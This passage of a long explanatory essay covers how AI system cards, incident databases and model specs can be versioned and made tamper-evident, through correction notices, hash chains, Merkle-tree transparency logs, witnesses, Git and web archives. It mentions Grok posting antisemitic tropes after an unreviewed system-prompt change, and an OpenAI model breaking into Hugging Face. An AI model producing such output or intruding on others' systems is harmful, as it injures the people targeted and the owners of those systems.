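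Now suppose the editors delete the entry without publishing a notice. The tracker's chart still counts the mayor's entry, because its data date from 1 March. In June the tracker downloads a new snapshot. If its program adds new entries and updates changed ones but never deletes missing ones, the false entry stays in the total indefinitely. If the program replaces the whole file, the entry disappears without explanation. In that case, if the editors have also added one new deepfake incident since March, the total is still 120 and the chart gives no sign that anything changed.

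With a notice, the withdrawn incident stays in the June snapshot as a row marked "withdrawn". The tracker's program can exclude it, count the new incident and record both changes. The tracker should also publish its own notice, since journalists and researchers may have copied the figure of 120 from the chart without visiting the original database. It should print the snapshot's date beside the chart so they can tell which version they used.

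The editors don't know who downloaded the March snapshot, so they can't contact everyone who did. NISO says publishers have the same problem, since they may not know where other copies of an article are. The database would therefore need a public list of withdrawn and corrected incidents that any program could check, and every new snapshot should include it.

A researcher who has published a study using the March data shouldn't quietly swap in the June file, because readers could then no longer reproduce the result. They should check whether the withdrawn incident affects the conclusion and publish a correction if it does. For scientific reviews, COPE's 2025 guidance even lets editors retract a review if its conclusions rely on content that a journal has corrected or retracted, according to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance*.

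Withdrawing one of 120 deepfake records would rarely matter that much, but withdrawing one of the broad records behind the earlier estimate of chatbot conversations about self-harm could.

The same fields would work for a system card. In the earlier example of a hacking test score that changed from 12 to 21 percent, the old score may already be in leaderboards, news stories and other companies' comparison tables. The machine-readable signal would need to identify the model, the test and the version of the card, so that anyone who had copied the old score could find and replace it.

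## How a cryptographic log exposes a rewritten record

A change notice helps only if the publisher writes one and leaves the old version unchanged. A company that hosts both could raise a test score in version 3 of a system card, edit the notice to match and keep the original dates. If the company also enters every version in a cryptographic log, outsiders can detect the rewrite without a copy of version 3, as long as one of them kept a 64-character fingerprint.

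### Hashes and linked time-stamps

The basic technique comes from two researchers at Bellcore, an American telephone research company. Their paper *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) compares digital files with laboratory notebooks. Inventors write dated entries in order on numbered, sewn-in pages, so removing a page or squeezing in an entry tends to leave traces. By contrast, people can change a digital file without leaving any mark on the disk.

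Haber and Stornetta saw four problems with the obvious remedy of sending a copy of the file to a time-stamping service, which records the date and keeps the copy. The service could read the document, large files would take a lot of bandwidth and storage, the service might lose or damage its copy, and it could help a client claim a false date.

Hashes solve the problems of privacy and size. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the function that certificate logs use, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Haber and Stornetta require that the hash be easy to compute and that nobody be able to find two different files with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, but finding one would take far more computing power than anyone has.

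The client sends the service a hash instead of the file. The service adds the date and a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the service can produce. The client keeps this signed receipt, so it doesn't matter if the service loses its records. If someone later changes "12 percent" to "21 percent" in the file, its hash will no longer match the one in the receipt.

A hash covers every character, including unimportant ones, so adding a cookie banner to a web page changes the page's hash. A log of system cards would work better with a fixed file, such as a PDF, than with the live page.

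That leaves the service that lies about dates. Haber and Stornetta's answer was to link each receipt to the one before it. In simplified form, the chain is:

`link(n) = H( link(n−1) || hash of document n || date n )`

Here H is the hash function and || joins the pieces end to end. Suppose the service stamps one document a day, and on Thursday a client bribes it to stamp a new document with Monday's date. Tuesday's link would have to include the new document, but Tuesday's client already has a receipt that doesn't. The service can't postdate a document either, because next Friday's receipt must contain hashes from requests that nobody has made yet.

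The service could still fabricate a whole chain of receipts, long enough to wear out anyone who tried to follow it, unless it had published its latest hash somewhere beyond its control. The company Surety has used this scheme since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). The article includes photographs of Haber in 2018 with a copy of The New York Times and the current hash circled in red. To rewrite the chain before that date, Surety would have to alter every surviving copy of the newspaper.

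A time-stamp shows that a document existed by a certain date, but the author may have written it much earlier. An AI company could use one to prove that it had finished a risk assessment before releasing a model, but not that the assessment was recent.

### A tree over eight versions of a system card

Chains are slow to check because a reader confirming one old entry has to recompute every link after it. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) proposed arranging the hashes in a tree instead. Modern logs use a version of this structure called a Merkle tree.

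Suppose a company has published eight versions of a system card. Under the rules that Laurie set out for certificate logs in 2013, the log's software first hashes each version to make a leaf, then hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one hash is left:

```
leaf hash = SHA-256( 0x00 || version )
node hash = SHA-256( 0x01 || left hash || right hash )

                      R8
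               /              \
             A                  B
          /     \            /     \
       h12       h34      h56       h78
       / \       / \      / \       / \
     h1   h2   h3   h4  h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The leaf h3 is the hash of version 3, h34 covers versions 3 and 4, A covers versions 1 to 4, and B covers versions 5 to 8. The top hash, R8, is the root. The single-byte prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish leaves from internal nodes. Without them, someone could join two hashes from inside the tree and present the result as a document in the log.

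A researcher who has a copy of version 3 and the root R8 can check that this exact text is in the log. The company supplies three hashes: h4, h12 and B. This is an inclusion proof, and the researcher uses it as follows:

1. Hash the copy of version 3 to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Combine h12 with h34 to get A.
4. Combine A with B, and compare the result with R8.

The researcher doesn't need to see the other seven versions. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576, the proof for a log with a million entries needs about twenty hashes, which take up 640 bytes.

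A consistency proof answers a different question, which is whether the company has only added to the log since the reader last looked. When the card had four versions, the root was R4, which is the same hash as A. A reader who saved R4 can come back after version 8 and ask for a proof. The company supplies B, and the reader checks whether:

`SHA-256( 0x01 || R4 || B ) = R8`

If the two sides match, the first four entries under the new root are identical to the four under the old one, and the reader can confirm this without having copies of any of them.

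One hash is enough here because four is a power of two. To go from six versions to eight, the company must supply A, h56 and h78. The reader combines A with h56 to reproduce the old root, then uses all three hashes to reproduce the new one. A consistency proof for a log with n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 21 for a million entries.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that in a log of 80 million events, proving that a random event was present might take 800 megabytes of data with a plain hash chain. The paper's tree needed 3 kilobytes. This saving hardly matters for one company's system cards, since anyone could download all the hashes, whether there were eight or eight thousand. The OECD's monitor, with about 14,500 incidents and hazards, is also small by comparison. A tree becomes more useful if many publishers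 share a log, or if readers' software checks a proof every time someone opens a document.

### Which check fails after a rewrite

Suppose the company has published all eight versions and wants it to look as if version 3 always said 21 percent. It overwrites version 3 instead of publishing an honest correction as a ninth version.

If it changes only the web page, an inclusion check exposes the change, because the altered text has a different leaf hash, h3′, and the steps above lead to a root other than R8.

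The company could also recompute the tree. The change to h3′ alters h34, A and the root, giving A′ and R8′. The altered text now passes an inclusion check against R8′. But a reader who saved R4 will ask for a consistency proof, so the company has to find some hash X for which:

`SHA-256( 0x01 || R4 || X ) = R8′`

Supplying B doesn't work, because R4 combined with B gives the old root, R8. The company made R8′ by combining A′ with B, and A′ differs from R4, so any X that worked would give two different inputs with the same hash. Nobody can find two such inputs, so the consistency check fails.

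| What the company does | Reader with no saved root | Reader who saved R4 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the page but not the log | Inclusion check fails | Inclusion check fails |
| Changes the page and recomputes the tree | All checks pass | Consistency check fails |
| Keeps both trees and shows each reader the one that fits | All checks pass | All checks pass |

The failed consistency check shows that at least one of the first four versions has changed, but not which one or how. To find that out, the reader would need the old leaf hashes and a copy of the original text. No reader working alone can detect the case in the last row of the table.

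### Split views, gossip and witnesses

Each time a log grows, its operator publishes a signed tree head, which states the number of entries, the time and the root, and carries the operator's digital signature. The signature prevents the operator from disowning the root later. If two signed heads give different roots for the same number of entries, anyone can verify that the operator has broken the append-only rule.

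But the log exposes a rewrite only if somebody obtains both heads. In a split view attack, the operator shows different histories to different groups of readers and keeps each group's history consistent. An AI company could recognise a few watchdogs by their internet addresses and show them the original system card, while showing everyone else the altered one.

Crosby and Wallach show how to catch such an operator, assuming that it is completely untrustworthy and is the log's only author. Auditors demand the two kinds of proof described above. If a valid consistency proof connects two roots, every entry that the older root covers must be the same under both. This guarantee requires at least one honest auditor, and auditors must be able to compare the roots they have received. "Tamper-evidence requires auditing," Crosby and Wallach write, because an operator who knows that nobody will check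 a particular root can tamper with the entries under it. They consider it impractical to stop an operator from destroying its own records, and don't try to.

Readers and auditors can compare roots through gossip, which means passing signed tree heads to each other. Laurie thought this was enough to give everyone a consistent view, but left the method for a later document. Gossip works only if people in the two groups exchange heads, but readers of a system card have no routine reason to contact each other.

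Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* uses witnesses instead. A witness is an independent party that stores the latest tree head it has signed for each log. To get a new head signed, the operator sends the witness a consistency proof, and the witness signs only if the proof shows that the new head extends the stored one. Readers' software accepts a head only if it has enough witness signatures, so readers no longer have to find each other. A witness stores very little, so it takes few resources to run.

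If readers require signatures from two of three witnesses, a company that wants to maintain two histories needs at least one witness to sign both, which an honest witness will refuse to do. But a single corrupt witness is enough to defeat this requirement, because the company can show a different history to each of the two honest witnesses and have the corrupt one sign both. If readers instead require eight signatures from ten witnesses, any two histories must share at least six signers, so the company would need six accomplices.

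Readers can accept fewer signatures if the people monitoring the log require more. In Valsorda's example, readers require three signatures out of ten. Monitors must then require at least eight, because any group of three and any group of eight will share at least one signer.

Witnesses don't examine the contents of log entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness for a log of firmware, the software built into devices, can't tell whether the firmware is legitimate. Likewise, a witness for a log of system cards would sign a test score whether it was true or false.

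### Certificate Transparency after DigiNotar

The largest test of these ideas is Certificate Transparency, which Google developed after the 2011 breach at DigiNotar. The attackers issued 531 fraudulent certificates for 344 domain names, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. The one used in Iran was for google.com, and the security firm Fox-IT found that the attackers had used it for weeks against about 300,000 people. The attack became public only after that certificate's contents appeared online on 28 August.

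Browsers would accept a google.com certificate from any authority they trusted, so Google could not have prevented this by choosing its own certificate authority more carefully. MIT Technology Review's *Fake Certificates Reveal Flaws in the Internet's Security* quotes a report which said that about 50 countries had jurisdiction over such authorities, and warned that any of those countries could force one to issue certificates for spying.

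Under Certificate Transparency, an authority sends each certificate to a public log and receives a signed receipt. In the original design, the receipt is a promise to add the certificate to the tree within a set time, usually 24 hours. The website presents its certificate with the receipts, and the browser checks them. The site's owner, or a monitoring service, watches the logs for certificates that the owner never requested. An attacker can still obtain a false certificate, but for browsers to accept it, it must be submitted to logs where the owner can see it.

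As the newsletter Educated Guesswork explains, Google could credibly threaten to reject unlogged certificates in Chrome only if so few sites used them that the browser would remain usable. Google therefore made it easier for certificate authorities to take part, for example by letting them register certificates with logs that other organisations ran instead of running their own.

Chromium's documentation dates the first logging requirement to 1 January 2015, for "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks. In May 2018, Chrome became the first browser to enforce logging more generally. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge with Apple's Update* (2021) notes that Chrome's market share made logging effectively compulsory for every website. Apple, Firefox and Edge have since begun enforcing it too. Encryption Consulting, a security vendor, reports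 that Chrome tightened its rules in June 2026 on how and where certificate authorities must log certificates.

Under Chrome's policy, a certificate that lasts up to 180 days needs receipts from two different logs, and a longer one needs three. At least two of the logs must have different operators. Chrome automatically rejects certificates that don't comply. It stops enforcing the policy if its list of approved logs hasn't been updated for 70 days, because an old browser might otherwise reject good certificates with receipts from newer logs it didn't recognise.

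The clearest evidence that Certificate Transparency logs have worked is that browsers have stopped trusting several certificate authorities. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) credits the logs for this and says that misissued certificates usually went unnoticed before the logs existed. Ayer runs a service that monitors the logs, so he has an interest in their success, and he doesn't estimate how many attacks they have prevented. But removing an authority from browsers is a public and drastic step that would put the company running it out of the certificate business.

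Exposure doesn't always lead to a prompt remedy. Ayer describes several incidents since 2019 in which authorities had to revoke large numbers of faulty certificates, in some cases every active certificate they had issued. Many authorities missed the deadline or declined to revoke them. Browser makers could at least make their software reject an authority's certificates. A watchdog that caught an AI company rewriting a system card could embarrass the company but couldn't block the document in this way.

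### How certificate logs have failed

In 2021, a single wrong bit made a log called Yeti 2022 unusable. On 30 June, Ayer's monitoring service built the tree from the log's first 65,569,149 entries and got a different root from the one the operator had signed. Ayer traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066, where the certificate was intact but its hash was missing from the tree.

The operator reported that the entry had "shifted one bit" before the tree head was signed. Ayer then took the correct hash and flipped its 256 bits one at a time until the result matched a hash in the tree. In Ayer's message to the log operators' mailing list, the correct hash begins "ty69" and the damaged one begins "ti69", but they are otherwise identical. Ayer thought the most likely cause was a hardware error, perhaps from a cosmic ray.

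The operator could not repair the log. It would have had to find a certificate with exactly the damaged hash to make the entry fit, or sign a second root for a tree size it had already signed to correct the root. The rules against rewriting entries also prevented the operator from fixing an honest mistake. Operators can recover from some errors, though. In an earlier failure, of a log called Nimbus 2018, the tree was sound, so the operator only had to correct the entries it was sending to readers.

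Web users noticed nothing when Yeti 2022 failed, because browsers required each certificate to have receipts from several logs. In May 2023, Ayer found another flipped bit in a log called Nessie2024, this time in a stored entry. The log's operator, DigiCert (2023), retired it that month. To withstand such failures, a publisher of safety documents would need to record each version in at least two logs run by different operators.

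By 2025, certificate logs had failed 23 times, and 16 of those failures were fatal to the log. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts six cases in which logs gave receipts for certificates they never added. Five logs missed their deadlines, and five had outages lasting several days. Four published inconsistent tree heads, which is what outsiders would see if a log rewrote its history or presented a split view.

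At least three of those four inconsistencies were accidents. One operator reused a live log's signing key for a test log, another connected a test log to a live log's storage, and a third botched a recovery from a database failure. Ayer's list doesn't attribute any failure to an operator deliberately rewriting history, although one failure involved a security breach and four have no confirmed cause. Ayer thinks the four unconfirmed cases probably came from software that accepted certificates faster than it could add them to the tree.

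A failed check would prove that an AI company had signed two incompatible histories, which it should never do. It would not show whether the cause was a cover-up or an engineer restoring the wrong backup, so people should be careful about accusing the company on that evidence alone. Investigators would still have to compare the old and new texts and ask what the company gained from the difference.

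### Logs and witnesses in 2026

Certificate logs have changed a lot since 2013, mainly because of their size. Aas (2025) points out in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Its older logs kept their entries in large databases and computed a fresh answer to each request. People trying to download a whole log sometimes overloaded it, so operators imposed limits that made monitoring slow.

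In the newer design, which Valsorda proposed in 2023, the operator stores the tree as ordinary files called tiles. Each full tile contains 256 hashes or 256 entries and never changes, so any web server can deliver it and others can keep copies. Readers' software downloads the tiles it needs and computes the proofs itself. The operator also waits until a certificate is in the tree before issuing a receipt, so a log can no longer issue a receipt and then fail to add the certificate. Let's Encrypt stopped writing to its older logs on 30 November 2025 and scheduled their shutdown for 28 February 2026. The new logs are also far cheaper, with the first costing about $10,000 a year, according to Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs*.

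Other operators have followed. Writing for the Chrome team in *Discussion*, DeBlasio (2025) reported that Chrome had accepted tile-based logs from three operators within nine months, and proposed dropping the rule that every certificate must also appear in an older log. Schanck (2026) noted in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* that by April 2026, tile-based logs usually added certificates within a minute. Small organisations can now run logs, although their logs also fail. IPng Networks, a small independent operator, lists one of its logs as retired because of a software bug.

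The IETF, an international standards body, is drafting a further change that would combine logging with issuing certificates. Certificate authorities would run logs of everything they issued, and each certificate would include an inclusion proof and signatures from outside parties that had checked the log. Certificates would then work more like the logs Valsorda recommends, in which readers' software checks actual proofs and witnesses guard against split views.

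Witness networks are less mature than the logs. Transparency.dev describes 15 small devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, run by volunteers around the world. But one Google team, TrustFabric, backs the whole network, and Transparency.dev says more independent operators would strengthen it. Google lists one witness for development and one for staging, the last stage of testing before full service, and says its production witness is still in preparation. IPng Networks also offers public witnesses and promises to support its testing witness until December 2029.

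Valsorda's demonstration, a directory where people look up each other's encryption keys, shows that witnessing is now easy to add but that its value depends heavily on who the witnesses are. Adding the log, its privacy protections and witness checks took fewer than 500 lines of code. The directory requires signatures from two of three witnesses: Google's development witness, one from the privacy company Mullvad, and one from Geomys. But Geomys is Valsorda's organisation and also runs the directory. It could cheat by showing one history to Google and another to Mullvad, and having its own witness sign both. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but an AI company's log shouldn't count signatures from a witness the company controls.

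### What a log leaves unproved

A log makes later changes to a system card detectable, even if the first version gave the wrong hacking score. Many logs contain only hashes, which can confirm that a document is the original but can't be used to reconstruct it. Valsorda warns operators who log hashes to store the original data first, because outsiders can't tell whether an operator has lost the data or is withholding something incriminating. If readers need the text itself and not just evidence that it existed, someone other than the company has to keep copies of each version.

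An inclusion proof also doesn't show that a version is the latest. A company could send a reader version 3 with a valid proof and not mention that version 8 had withdrawn the score. In Valsorda's first release of the directory, the operator could similarly have hidden recent entries from monitors by showing them an old tree head. The fix was to check the time on the witnesses' signatures. To find the latest version of a document, readers currently have to download the whole log. Valsorda and colleagues are developing an index to make this search more efficient, and expected it to be ready by the end of 2026.

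A cryptographic log doesn't ensure that a company enters every version. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra showed one set of test scores for part of an afternoon and another set by the evening. If OpenAI had kept a log and entered only the final text, every proof would have been valid, but the log would not have contained the earlier scores. Someone could have caught the omission only by saving the page before the scores changed and comparing it with the log. A log also wouldn't show a test that a company ran and decided not to publish.

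Certificates avoid much of this problem because browsers reject unlogged ones. Google's log for software written in the Go programming language works similarly, since the standard download tool checks each package against it. Site owners also know which certificates they requested, but nobody outside an AI company knows how many versions of a system card should exist.

A regulator could come closest to the browser's role by treating a safety framework or system card as published only once it is in a log, but none of the California, New York or EU laws described earlier does this. Browsers display logged and unlogged system cards the same way, so most readers wouldn't notice if a company stopped logging its cards.

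## Changelogs, code repositories, web archives and logs compared

A publisher can keep a useful history without running a transparency log. It can post old versions beside a changelog, put the text in a public code repository, rely on outsiders to save its pages, or send a hash of each version to a time-stamping service. These methods usually cost less than a log with witnesses, so the case for a log depends on what it provides that they don't.

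The table compares how the designs handle five failures. The publisher may replace the current text without saying so (a silent edit), insert a new text into the history with an old date (a backdated version), or delete a version. It may also show different texts to different readers (a split view), or close down and take its website offline.

| Design | Silent edit | Backdated version | Deleted version | Split view | Publisher closes down |
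|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changelog with old versions | Readers can't tell | Readers can't tell | Readers can't tell | Readers can't tell | The history disappears |
| Public Git repository | The history shows it, unless the owner rewrites the history | Holders of an earlier copy can tell | Holders of an earlier copy still have it | Readers can tell if they compare hashes | Copies survive |
| Third-party capture | The archive has both texts if each was online during a capture | A capture from the claimed date can disprove it | The archive still has any version it captured | The archive has only the text it received | Copies survive as long as the archive does |
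| Time-stamped hash | Holders of the old receipt can tell | The receipt has the real date | The receipt survives, but not the text | Readers can't tell | Receipts survive, but not the text |
| Witnessed log | Readers can tell if they check the text against the log | The log has the real date | The hash survives, but not the text | Readers can tell if enough witnesses are honest | Proofs survive if someone copied the log, but not the text |

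A reader who happened to save the old page can detect a silent edit under any of these designs. Cryptography helps most against backdating, split views and publishers that rewrite their own archives, but it does not preserve the text.

### Changelogs and Git repositories

Anthropic's page of old safety policies shows that a publisher can provide a useful version history with only dated files and written explanations. But if the company replaced one of those files, a new visitor could not tell. None of the edits described earlier involved a company altering old versions in its own archive, so this weakness is so far theoretical.

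Git, the version-tracking system that NewsDiffs used for news articles, offers more protection. Programmers save each version as a "commit", and Git computes a hash for it from the files and from the commit before it. In simplified form:

`commit hash = H( files || previous commit's hash || author || date || message )`

Suppose a company commits a system card in March with a hacking score of 12 percent, changes the score to 21 percent in April and fixes a spelling mistake in May. It then wants to pretend that the score was always 21 percent. Rebuilding the March commit changes its hash and the hashes of the April and May commits, but Git lets the owner upload the rebuilt chain over the old one, an operation called a force push. A researcher who copied the repository in April has hashes that no longer appear in the public history, and Git will report the mismatch when the researcher next updates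 the copy. Someone who first visits in June will see an orderly history that begins at 21 percent.

Git takes a commit's date from the computer that makes it, so the company can also give the rebuilt commit its original March date. The researcher may struggle to convince anyone else, because anybody can create a repository with any contents and the company could say that the April copy was a fake. A digital signature on each commit would settle whether the copy was real, but Git doesn't require one. Many repositories also still use SHA-1, an old hash function for which researchers produced two different files with the same hash in 2017. Git now checks for that kind of attack and can use SHA-256 instead.

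A public repository's protection against undetected rewriting therefore depends on how many people copy it. The CVE list, a catalogue of publicly known security flaws in software, is copied widely. Each flaw has its own file in a repository on GitHub, the largest host for such projects, and a rejected entry keeps its number and a note of the reason. Security companies download the list constantly, so a rewritten history would conflict with a great many copies. In April 2025, the US government's contract with MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the list, nearly lapsed. New entries might have stopped, but the copies would have preserved the old ones. Few people download an AI company's safety documents every day, so a public repository of those documents would have less of this protection.

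OpenAI uses GitHub for its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI put the text in the public domain in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, so anyone may republish a copy if the original disappears. It also said there that it would stop writing a blog post about every update. The repository archives every version released since 12 February 2025, but not the 2024 original. By October 2025 it had only three commits. Readers can compare the releases, but they can't follow the internal drafts, to which dozens of employees have contributed.

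Even a perfect history of the Model Spec would not show how a model behaved on a given day. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the text usually aims up to three months ahead of current behaviour and that training may lag behind updates. Someone investigating an incident would need to know which version OpenAI had used to train the model involved. Mismatched versions also affect OpenAI's chart of how well successive models comply with the spec. OpenAI acknowledges that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

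The gap between published and working text was more serious at xAI. On 14 May 2025 someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt that Grok, xAI's chatbot, uses on the social network X. A system prompt consists of the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, the change bypassed the company's review process, and xAI responded by publishing the prompts on GitHub. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) records that xAI promised regular updates. xAI was disclosing more than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, where the institute found no transparency about system prompts.

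In July 2025 Grok began posting antisemitic tropes. xAI blamed a prompt that included a line telling Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. He noted that xAI updated the prompt repository by hand and urged it to publish each prompt automatically on deployment. The omission may not have been deliberate, since the line could have been in a part of the software that xAI had never published. Willison (2025), in *15th July 2025*, then linked to a commit in which xAI disclosed its next round of changes, including a new instruction to base answers on "independent analysis".

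A witnessed log of that repository would have had the same gap, because xAI had never put the line in the repository. To close the gap, xAI would have to make its servers reject any prompt whose hash was not in the log. Outsiders would still need an auditor to confirm that the servers did this.

### Copies kept by outsiders

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine records the time at which it saves each copy of a web page, so publishers don't choose the dates themselves. It has saved more than a trillion pages since 1996, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine to stop AI*. But it relies on websites to let its software in, and in 2026 many news publishers stopped doing so.

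News outlets that block the Internet Archive mainly worry that AI companies will use it to collect articles for training, as Lozo (2026) explains in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive’s*. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) cites an analysis that found 23 major news sites were blocking the archive's crawler, the program that fetches pages. The Guardian lets the crawler in but filters its own articles out of the Wayback Machine's public pages, so the archive may hold copies that ordinary readers can't easily see.

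Counts of the news sites that block the Internet Archive vary widely. The Next Web names four large outlets and adds at least 241 other news organisations in nine countries. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports a later count of more than 340 by Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism, and says the number has soared. But Nieman Lab counted local news sites in the United States that limit the archive's access in some way. The difference between the two counts doesn't measure growth because they cover different groups of sites.

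The archive's own failures have also left gaps. Nieman Lab reported in October 2025 that the Wayback Machine had saved far fewer copies of major news homepages since May, after some of its collection projects broke down.

These blocks matter more for incident records than for system cards, because editors build incident records from news reports. The AI Incident Database keeps its own copy of each report, but if a newspaper later rewrites one, there may be no independent copy to show which text came first. AI companies could block the crawler from their safety pages just as easily.

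Specialised trackers fill some of the gaps. ConductAtlas, the commercial service mentioned earlier, follows 789 policy documents from 343 platforms. According to *How the archive is captured and verified*, ConductAtlas' software fetches each document daily and computes a SHA-256 hash. If the hash has changed, the software compares the old and new text to filter out irrelevant page elements. It then saves the new version with the time, the web address and, where possible, a reference to a Wayback Machine copy. Anthropic's Claude models help classify the content and rate its severity.

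ConductAtlas publishes its hashes on its own website, so if it altered a saved document, it could publish a new hash as well. The reference to the Wayback Machine lets readers compare the document with a second archive's copy, but only if that archive captured the same version.

In August and September 2026, ConductAtlas saved OpenAI's system card pages a few minutes after midnight UTC, which is just after 8 p.m. Eastern time. A tracker on that schedule would have first saved the Astra launch post after the scores were altered.

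### Nine alerts and no change to the safety text

Between 2 August and 10 September 2026, ConductAtlas issued nine alerts about OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. None recorded a change to the safety content. Six were about links to other OpenAI articles, two were about formatting, and ConductAtlas later withdrew the ninth.

On 7 September, ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reported that OpenAI had "removed a reference to a security incident article". The article was about the break-in at Hugging Face by one of OpenAI's models, so a hurried reader might have suspected a cover-up. The side-by-side comparison from ConductAtlas (2026) supports a duller explanation. The page ends with a "Keep reading" list of three recent OpenAI posts:

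| 5 September | 7 September |
|---|---|
| Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | An Alien Mind (6 September) |
| Path to Astra (1 September) | Research acceleration (6 September) |
| The Hugging Face incident (26 August) | Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |

OpenAI had published two new posts, which pushed the two oldest off the list. The same post had triggered an alert when it appeared on the page for another model, GPT-5.5. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded it on 27 August as a newly added reference to a security incident.

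Two days after the Hugging Face post dropped off, the list changed again and the page lost its title, which produced another alert. ConductAtlas rated these changes low in severity and said the safety disclosures had not changed, so a careful subscriber would not have been misled for long. But subscribers still had to read the alerts, and at the same rate, a watchdog following 50 such pages would get about 11 a day and might miss an important one.

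On 7 October, ConductAtlas introduced an improved program for extracting text, ran it on the two captures behind an alert from 27 August, and found that they contained the same text. It withdrew the alert the next day. ConductAtlas' *Change record · Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) now replaces the alert and attributes the supposed change to the way the service had read the page. This is a good correction notice because it gives a date and a reason and is entered in a public log. It also shows that a tracker's history needs revising for the same reasons as the documents it tracks.

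A more basic problem is that ConductAtlas tracked the GPT-5 web page, while the system card itself is a separate PDF. By ConductAtlas's count, the page had 13 or 14 sentences, including the list of links. If OpenAI had changed a test score in the PDF and left the page alone, a tracker that compared only the page would have recorded nothing.

According to a one-sentence note on the GPT-5.5 page, OpenAI updated the card on 24 April 2026 to add information about safeguards for developers' access to the model. The note is more informative than any of the alerts about links, but a reader would still need the earlier card to see exactly what OpenAI added.

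### Choosing a file to log

A log of web pages would have the same noise problem, but worse, because every link added to a page would become a permanent entry with its own valid proof. The publisher should instead designate one canonical file as the official text, such as the PDF of a system card, and log only that file. Each version should have its own number and permanent web address, and the ordinary web page can link to the latest one.

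Once a file is logged, the publisher must keep it unchanged. Software often writes the time of creation into a PDF, so exporting the same document twice can produce two files that look identical but have different hashes. If the publisher re-exports version 3 to make it load faster, the new file won't match the log, and readers who check it may suspect tampering. The new file should have its own log entry, with a note that only the format has changed.

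An incident record has no natural file, because a database assembles the page from separate fields whenever someone opens it. Editors would need to export the fields in a fixed form. These two lines contain the same information:

```
{"incident": 57, "date": "2026-03-01", "status": "active"}
{"date": "2026-03-01", "incident": 57, "status": "active"}
```

Two files can contain the same record but have different hashes because their field order, spacing or date formats differ. The database therefore needs a rule for all three. Its operators also have to decide what belongs in the file. It should include the title, description, tags, editor's notes and list of attached reports, but not menus or page-view counts. Leaving out the list of reports would reduce the number of entries, but editors could then remove a piece of evidence without changing the hash.

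The Hazard-Aware System Card, which Red Hat employees propose in *Blueprints of Trust*, would suit this approach. Software would generate each card in a structured, machine-readable format as the AI system is built. The software would also check that the required fields were present, add a digital signature and produce a web page. People would mostly read the web page, so someone would have to check that it matched the signed file.

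The proposal includes signatures and version numbers but no transparency log. In its example, the changelog for an imaginary health chatbot lists versions 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3. There may never have been a version 1.1, or the company may have withdrawn it, and valid signatures on the three listed versions can't show which. If the company had recorded version 1.1 in a transparency log when it appeared, the entry would still be there.

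### Time-stamps, software logs and SCITT

The cheapest cryptographic option is to send the canonical file's hash to an outside time-stamping service. The publisher doesn't have to run any servers, and it can give the receipt to anyone who downloads the file. This prevents backdating if the service is honest, but it doesn't commit the publisher to a single history. A company could stamp one system card with a score of 12 percent and another with 21 percent on the same afternoon, then a year later show only whichever suited it better, with a genuine receipt. If the company had recorded both cards in a public log, anyone could find the one it didn't show.

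Programmers already use logs of this kind every day. Since 2019, Go's download tool has looked up new public packages in Google's log. It has also stored the latest tree head it received and checked that later ones extend it, so developers audit the log automatically.

In Go, a log and a Git repository can hold different versions of the same package. In February 2025 the security company Socket described a malicious package that imitated a popular database tool. The attacker had published it in 2021, then changed the version label on GitHub to point to harmless code. People who reviewed the package on GitHub saw only the harmless code, while Google's download service kept delivering the malicious version it had stored. The change in Git could not alter the stored version, but nobody compared the two and raised the alarm for more than three years.

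Sigstore, a free service for signing software, removes the need for a publisher to keep a long-lived signing key. A publisher that signs its own files must protect a secret key for years, and a thief who steals the key can sign false documents. With Sigstore, the signer logs in to an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, and the service records the signature in a public log. Someone who takes over the account could still sign a false system card, but the signature would appear in the log, where the company could notice it.

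Until recently, each of these systems had its own format. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general one called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). The IETF published the architecture in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first formal stage of its standards process. In July, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed the specification for how programs communicate with a SCITT service as still awaiting final editing.

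The standard's main examples concern software, but its terms translate easily:

| SCITT term | Meaning for a system card |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The AI company that signs the card |
| Subject | A fixed name for the card, the same for every version |
| Signed statement | The card or its hash, with the company's signature |
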